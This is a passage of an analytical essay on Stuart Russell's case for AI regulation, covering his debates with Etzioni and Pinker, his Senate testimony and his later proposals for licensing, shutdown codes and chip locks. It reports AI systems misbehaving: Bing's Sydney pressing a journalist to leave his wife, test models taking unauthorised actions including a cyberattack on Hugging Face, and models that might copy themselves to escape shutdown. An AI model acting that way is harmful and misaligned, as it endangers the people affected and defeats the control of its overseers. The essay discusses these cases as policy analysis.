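Rutherford also did not speak for all scientists in the field. According to UnHerd, the radiochemist Frederick Soddy had already argued in 1909 that atoms could yield enormous energy, and his work inspired H. G. Wells to write a novel about nuclear war. The famous interval is also only the time between Rutherford's denial and Szilard's idea. Szilard did not demonstrate fission with neutrons until March 1939, five and a half years later.

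The story does support the smaller claim that an eminent scientist's confidence is a poor reason to put the chance of a discovery at zero, and Russell's argument needs no more than that. Russell himself provides a more recent example. In 2020 he told Pinker that deep learning would "hit a wall" unless researchers brought back older AI ideas, and that such systems could not usefully acquire knowledge by reading a book. Models that learn mainly from text have since far exceeded that description.

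"Of Myths and Moonshine" also sets a standard of evidence. Russell concedes that Szilard's story proves nothing about AI, but says that nobody needs proof, only "a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility". He thought his argument about badly specified objectives met that standard, but many arguments based on faster computers or spontaneous evil intent did not.

### Did Russell claim a duty to warn?

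There is no clear record of Russell using the phrase "duty to warn" before 2023. The 2015 research paper he wrote with Dewey and Tegmark mentions a "duty of AI researchers", but this is a duty to make AI beneficial, which a researcher could fulfil without warning the public.

In 2016 Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote that it was better to acknowledge the risks than to deny them. In 2020 he told Pinker that it was "reasonable" to point out a way in which a technology could fail, and that nobody could fix such failures without talking about them. In an October 2021 Guardian interview, *‘Yeah, we’re spooked’*, he compared the advance of AI to the development of the atom bomb. He said researchers had spent most of the field's history in the laboratory, "mostly failing to get stuff to work", and now had to "grow up very quickly". He asked for a code of conduct for researchers,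 new laws and international treaties. In 2014 he had written that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, which seemed to him infeasible and misdirected.

These statements imply a duty to warn the public only if two premises are added. The first is that people who foresee a grave danger, and can help prevent it without much sacrifice, ought to do so. Most people would accept that, although researchers who speak out can lose their jobs or reputations. The second is that telling other researchers isn't enough. Nuclear engineers, Russell's favourite comparison, usually report a design flaw to colleagues and regulators before they go to a newspaper. In 2021 AI had few regulators to tell, and the companies building it could make money by continuing. That strengthens the case for telling the public, but that case is an inference from what Russell said.

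Russell came nearest to putting such a duty into practice at Berkeley's Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Has Been Selected As Inaugural Director of Kavli Center* (2021) announced his appointment in the same month as the Reith broadcasts. The Kavli Center opened in January 2022 and began with gene editing, neuroscience and AI. Its founders included Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

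According to The Kavli Foundation's *Introducing The Kavli Centers for Ethics, Science, and the Public*, the Berkeley centre would change how scientists train, and the foundation wanted the public to join discussions before a discovery had taken effect. Russell told ActuIA that the centre would produce scientific leaders with "real training in the philosophical analysis" of ethical questions. The plan also let the public help define which human interests science should serve, rather than only hear warnings from experts.

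### The dispute with Etzioni over a survey

In September 2016, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, argued that most experts saw no danger, in an MIT Technology Review article headed "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". If he was right, a scientist who warned of danger would have more to explain. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, his evidence came from a single question that AAAI had sent that March to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for long records of achievement. AAAI quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

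Eighty people answered, or 41 per cent:

| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell replied that he had never asked the experts about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known people warning about AI as unworried. They wrote that, by the same logic, people should ignore climate change.

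They also cited Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, which did cover consequences. More than half of those who replied thought there was at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity.

Dafoe and Russell were right about the main point, because a question about dates can't measure worry. But their 15 per cent figure combines bad outcomes with existential catastrophe, so it does not show that half the experts feared extinction. They also joked that Etzioni's headline could have been that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable, but expecting something is not the same as thinking it inevitable. In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He also said that scientists should assess the risk using data, but did not say how his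 question measured it.

### Pinker on the cost of alarm

Pinker objected more broadly, telling Russell that talk of superintelligence often made as much sense if one replaced the word with "magic", and that the frightening stories all depended on foolish designers. Engineers don't design a car only to get from A to B as fast as possible, he argued. They also add brakes, a steering wheel and a silencer, and they test it. He said a machine that pursued one goal regardless of everything else would be stupid rather than superintelligent.

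Russell replied that the number of goals makes no difference, because any set of goals amounts to one ranking of possible futures, which will still leave things out. Nobody lists the colour of the sky among the things people value, he said, but many would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. He doubted that testing would catch such omissions, because Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed a fault in its arithmetic.

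This answers Pinker's point about single goals, but not his point that nobody sensible would give an untested machine control of the planet's infrastructure. That point depends on how careful companies are when they compete.

Pinker also thought that warnings could do harm. He argued that fear of nuclear power had deprived the world of a good way to limit climate change, although the accident at Three Mile Island killed no one, and that fear had similarly held back genetically modified crops. Russell drew the opposite lesson from nuclear power. He said the industry had shrunk by a factor of ten or more after Chernobyl because people had paid too little attention to the risks. That was an exaggeration. Construction of new reactors slowed sharply, but the world's reactors produced more electricity in 2020 than in 1986. The two accounts are compatible, because the Chernobyl accident caused the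 fear, and an earlier warning that prevented the accident would also have prevented much of the fear.

Pinker also worried that clever people would waste their time. He said that if extinction counts as an infinite loss, any possibility deserves attention, including the evolution of "toxic killer gerbils" that nibble everyone to death. Russell answered that if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding such gerbils, it would be sensible to ask whether that was a good idea.

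Russell's reply about gerbils improves on the standard he set in 2014, which required only a more than infinitesimal chance. That standard is too low because almost anything meets it. In the reply, he adds the condition that people must be working hard to create the thing in question, and his argument about objectives explains how it could do harm.

The case also works without infinities. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people means an average of 8,000 deaths, which would justify a warning and some research. At one in a billion the average falls to eight, but nobody can reliably tell those two probabilities apart. How likely a danger must be to justify a warning should therefore depend on what the person giving it asks for. Asking governments to stop a technology that might cure diseases needs much stronger evidence than asking colleagues to study a problem, which requires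 little sacrifice.

Russell's forecast in 2020 was close to Pinker's. He did not think it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because people would probably get some early warnings and would then either find a way to make it safe or restrict it severely. His optimism therefore depended on people looking for the danger and reacting to it. Pinker thought ordinary engineering would deal with the danger without any talk of extinction. Russell replied that solving a problem without mentioning it was closer to the culture of the Communist Party committee at Chernobyl, which kept insisting that nothing bad was happening, than to a culture of safety.

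## The 2023 Senate testimony and what Russell has asked for since

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, politicians soon wanted to hear from people like Russell. In March 2023, according to *Elon Musk’s only expert witness at the OpenAI trial*, he co-signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On 25 July Russell testified before a Senate subcommittee with Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. All three had signed the May statement.

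### Goals that nobody can inspect

In *Human Compatible*, Russell traced the danger to designers who give machines the wrong objective. Language models fit that description only in part, because they may also acquire goals that nobody chose as developers train them to predict the next word and then to give answers that people rate highly. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, argued that this made the danger greater.

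He reasons that the models learn to imitate text written by people, who choose their words for a purpose, such as winning an argument, getting elected or persuading someone to marry them. A system that imitates those choices well may pick up the purposes too, and something in a conversation may then activate one of them. The purposes need not be consistent, so the same model might try to persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax. Russell thought it could be fine for a machine to pursue human-like goals on a person's behalf, but not for itself.

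His main example was "Sydney", an early version of GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing search engine. In February 2023 it produced pages of text declaring love for Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist, and urging him to leave his wife. Roose tried and failed to change the subject to garden rakes. In response, Microsoft limited conversations to five prompts.

The episode fits Russell's account, but it also has a simpler explanation. Stories are full of lovesick characters, and a system that predicts text will tend to continue a love scene once it has begun. Which explanation is right matters less if the system can also send emails and spend money, because a system that imitates a jealous lover well enough will also act like one. Russell said only that models "may" be forming goals, but he was more definite that nobody had a way to find out.

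### What language models lacked in 2023

Russell thought that language models were probably one piece of the AGI puzzle and that more data and computing power were unlikely to supply the rest. The models had no memory beyond the text in front of them. They passed each input through a fixed number of layers, so they could not deliberate for long and planned badly. Even after training on millions of examples, they could not reliably add long numbers.

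He said that AGI would need several conceptual breakthroughs, and named three:

- a design that guarantees a consistent internal model of the world, rather than just a predictor of text;
- a cumulative way of learning and discovering, like the centuries of physics that led to the detection of gravitational waves;
- a way to plan and manage activity over long periods.

The remark about arithmetic has aged worst. Mathematicians had worked for decades to find the fewest steps needed to multiply two very large n-by-n matrices. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the minimum is about n^2.25, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

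The fixed number of layers also limits models less than it seemed to. Developers have since trained them to write out long chains of working before they answer. The amount of computation per word is still fixed, but a model can write many thousands of words to work through a hard problem.

Planning has also improved. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a model that worked for 60 hours with one researcher and found an attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. Progress on memory is harder to judge. Many AI agents now keep notes in files and read them back later, which gets around the limit Russell described, but taking notes is not the same as learning from experience.

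Russell's doubts about scaling have held up better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms had contributed the most to the recent growth in capabilities. But Russell had expected the missing ideas to come largely from outside deep learning, and most of the progress has come from within it.

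Russell's list described the models of 2023 fairly well but was a poor guide to how long their weaknesses would last. He told the senators, though, that nobody could easily predict when researchers would find the missing pieces, and he repeated the story of Rutherford and Szilard as a warning against complacency.

### A prize too large for governments to match

In his testimony, Russell again put the value of general-purpose AI at about $14 quadrillion. This is a net present value, which is what a stream of future income is worth today. A tenfold rise in the world's output would add roughly $900 trillion a year. If that continued for ever, it would be worth about $14 quadrillion now, at a discount rate of about 6.5 per cent a year. The estimate is generous because it assumes that the gains start at once.

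Russell called the prize of AGI a magnet that pulls harder as it gets closer. At the hearing he said that about $10 billion a month was going into AGI start-ups, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research. No government agency could match that, so he wanted rules to make companies spend their own money on safety.

Russell admitted that nobody knew how to write the obvious rule, a ban on only those systems that could cause human extinction, or even how to identify the systems that might lead to them. The law also could not require an approved design, as it can for nuclear reactors, because none existed. He said that if the available methods for making language models behave were reactors, they would "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently".

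### Safety first, then sale

Russell therefore proposed putting the burden of proof on the provider. Makers of aircraft and medicines must show that their products meet safety criteria before they can sell them, and he wanted the same for AI. He said "so be it" if a company could not do that.

Since nobody could write the full criteria, he suggested starting with behaviour that almost everyone would find unacceptable, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers, defaming real people or helping terrorists make biological weapons. A system that did any of these would have to leave the market until its maker could show that it would never do so again. The maker would then have to understand its own product or risk going out of business. Fortune (2023) reported Russell saying that September that the rule "puts the existential risk on the company".

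He made clear that a system could pass all these tests and still be dangerous. The tests were a minimum, and a way to push developers into research on control.

To support this proposal, Russell also wanted the government to license providers and register hardware, software and possibly large training runs. Providers would have to build in a way to shut a system down, and use it if the system began to copy itself. A new federal agency would write detailed rules, because the technology changed too quickly for Congress. As evidence, he cited the European Union, which had to add a section on language models to its AI Act after drafting had begun. He also asked for an international coordinating body, a right to know whether one is talking to a machine, and a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people.

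### Where the witnesses differed

*Oversight of A.I* (2024), the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's official record of the hearing, shows three witnesses agreeing about most things. When Senator Marsha Blackburn asked whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, Russell answered "No."

The witnesses differed over whether to create a new agency. Russell said there was "no doubt" that the country would need one. Bengio also wanted a single agency, partly so that the United States could speak with one voice abroad. Amodei did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one did the work, as long as it happened fast. He feared that within two or three years AI could supply the missing steps for making biological weapons.

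Amodei also put more weight on testing. Without reliable measurements, he said, any system of regulation would be "a rubber stamp". He wanted tests to catch dangers before release, and recalls for those the tests missed. The order matters because, although a company can recall a chatbot that defames people, it may not be able to recall one that has already copied itself across the internet.

They disagreed more about open models, which anyone can download. Bengio said that the government could stop companies from releasing any more large ones. Amodei saw little danger in small and medium-sized models but thought the trend towards larger ones was very dangerous. Russell spoke about liability, saying that a company that sold enriched uranium in supermarkets could not escape blame for a bomb by printing advice on the packet about how much to keep in one place.

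Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, feared that two or three corporations would control AI. He questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, which the press had put at 10 per cent or more. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that industries often capture the agencies meant to regulate them, so he also wanted citizens to be able to sue. He did not expect anyone to pause AI development, which he compared to a gold rush.

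### Cost, competition and the meaning of "safe"

Russell answered the complaint that licensing would be a burden by saying that about 50,000 new restaurants open in the United States every year, even though each needs about ten permits.

This is a fair reply about licences, but not about proof of safety, because restaurants do not have to prove that no customer will ever fall ill. By Russell's own account, ChatGPT had already invented crimes and attributed them to real people, so a strict ban on defamation would probably have removed every major language model from sale in 2023. Russell seemed willing to accept that, since he told developers who found the rules too hard that this was "no excuse". He also told the senators that there was no real trade-off between safety and innovation, because a system that harms people is not good AI. That argument is too hasty, because most uses of those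 models harmed nobody, and people would have lost those uses too.

A second objection is that licensing protects large companies, which can afford the lawyers and the testers. Hawley's fear about two or three corporations is similar. Russell did not answer this objection directly, but he acknowledged in his written testimony that licensing authorities could be "cumbersome and potentially restrictive". He suggested that computers might one day run only programs that carry a proof of their own safety, which the hardware could check. A small company could then sell its software without asking permission, but it would still have to produce the proof, which would probably be easier for a large company.

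The hardest problem is deciding what companies would have to prove. "Safe" is vague compared with "does not copy itself to another computer", which is reasonably precise. In *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), an interview with the German business newspaper Handelsblatt, Russell said that AI companies should have to prove that their systems are safe and benefit people, but conceded that "safe" is much easier to define for an aircraft. With his list of unacceptable behaviour, he avoids this difficulty by asking companies to prove less. The list gives them a reason to learn how to control their systems, but it cannot identify the systems that might cause extinction.

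### What Congress did, and a broken red line

Hawley asked at the hearing whether Congress would do anything. That September he and Blumenthal published an outline for a law with licences and an independent oversight body, but Congress did not pass such a law. Russell was still asking for licences and minimum safety standards in a June 2026 Guardian column, which AInauten summarised in *Will it take a ‘Chernobyl-scale disaster’ for us to regulate AI?* (2026).

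In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI, which has not become law. The magazine Reason objected, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), that the bill would cover systems already in use. Whether or not Reason is right about this bill, Russell described the same drafting problem to the Senate in 2023.

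By then AI systems had crossed one of Russell's original red lines, breaking into other computers. Fortune (2026) reported that models in internal testing at Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the penalty Russell had proposed, removal from the market, did not cover models still in internal testing.

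The shutdown rule would not have worked well either, because a company cannot switch off a system in response to an attack it has not noticed. According to an earlier report in Fortune (2026), Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests. The case strengthens Russell's argument that developers do not fully control what they build. It also shows that rules about sale come too late for some risks. If developers had to register training runs, which Russell had mentioned only as a possibility, regulators would at least know that unreleased models exist.

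### From red lines to a prohibition

Russell returned to the Senate in December 2023 for a closed forum on "doomsday scenarios". In his *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he reduced his proposals to one principle: developers must rigorously demonstrate to regulators that a system is safe before releasing it. Until someone could define "safe", he wanted developers to prove at least that a system would not copy itself, break into other computers, reveal classified information or defame people.

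He also extended the idea to open models. Every copy would have to register itself and contain code that let a regulator shut it down. But Russell wrote in the same statement that users could very easily remove the safety training from open models, and someone who can do that can probably remove the shutdown code as well.

Russell's position hardened in 2025. An open letter that year called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it was shown to be safe and had public support. Supporters argued that existing systems already deceived and manipulated people in ways researchers could not fully control, according to Improve the News' *Open Letter Calls for Superintelligence Development Ban*. In the Handelsblatt interview, Russell applied the condition to AGI, saying it should not exist until scientists are convinced they know how to make it safe and the public broadly accepts it.

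This follows the logic of his Senate testimony, where the provider must also prove safety first, but it sets a stricter condition. A company can satisfy a regulator by passing a test, but it cannot secure public acceptance that way, and a scientific consensus could take decades or never arrive. The argument for this condition is that nobody can recall a superintelligence. Its weakness is again the definition, because regulators would have to recognise a forbidden system before anyone finished building it.

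### What company heads tell Russell

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Russell blamed governments more than companies. He told the news agency AFP that letting private firms "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" was a "total dereliction of duty" (*AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, Business Recorder).

Russell told NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, that nearly all the leading chief executives admitted the risk was enormous and that several had privately wished they could stop. One had told him that the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because governments would then regulate. In Noema's *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, he said that they carry on because investors would replace any chief executive who stopped alone, so each would stop only if all the others did. He said that Amodei and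 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had both taken that position in public.

Nobody else can check the private conversations, and executives have reasons to describe their products as immensely powerful. But a July 2026 open letter signed by more than 1,300 employees of leading laboratories supports Russell's account of the race. As quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

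Russell used the letter in another Guardian column to argue that fear of catastrophe was no longer a fringe position. AInauten's *Experts are warning*, a summary of the column, points out that the letter sets no threshold for halting a model. The signatures are good evidence that people inside the laboratories want a way to slow down together, but not that the signatories support a prohibition.

In May 2026 Russell testified in court for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI and accused its co-founder Sam Altman of breaking a promise to keep it a non-profit. Musk's lawyers paid Russell $5,000 an hour, according to SecurityWeek. He told the court that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was a threat to humanity. PC Gamer reported evidence that people at Google DeepMind also felt trapped in a race.

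The fee is a reason for some caution, and so is Musk's part in funding the 2015 research grants, one of which went to Russell's own project. But Russell had been making the same argument unpaid for years. His evidence had limited bearing on the case. The judge had told the lawyers not to let the dangers of AI distract them, and eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) concluded that he had not answered the central legal question.

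### A lock in the chip

In June 2026 Russell told the German magazine Der Spiegel that humanity was losing control of AI and that it was insane to ignore the warning signs. *AI Apocalypse Warning*, osna.fm's report on the interview, says in its headline that he urged a global moratorium.

By November, Russell was also worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter and which no moratorium could recall. He told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that within a year they might be as dangerous as handing weapons to billions of people. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) summarises the interview. He particularly feared that users would remove the safeguards and make biological weapons. Since nobody can contain software once it is public, he suggested that manufacturers build an unremovable security lock into chips. He also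 wanted AI agents to have a cryptographic shutdown code that a dangerous model could not decipher, disable or escape by copying itself.

The lock builds on an idea from his 2023 testimony, where he proposed that computers should run only programs they have verified as safe. Very few factories can make advanced chips, and each costs tens of billions of dollars, so governments could supervise them far more easily than downloads. This makes the lock more practical than the shutdown code he had wanted in every open copy. But it would not affect chips people already own, and whoever decided which programs could run would have great power over everyone else's computers. The chip would also need to distinguish safe programs from dangerous ones. A simple version could require a signature from an approved developer, but that would again require the licensing authority. Checking the program's safety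 directly would require the definition that Russell told the Senate nobody had.
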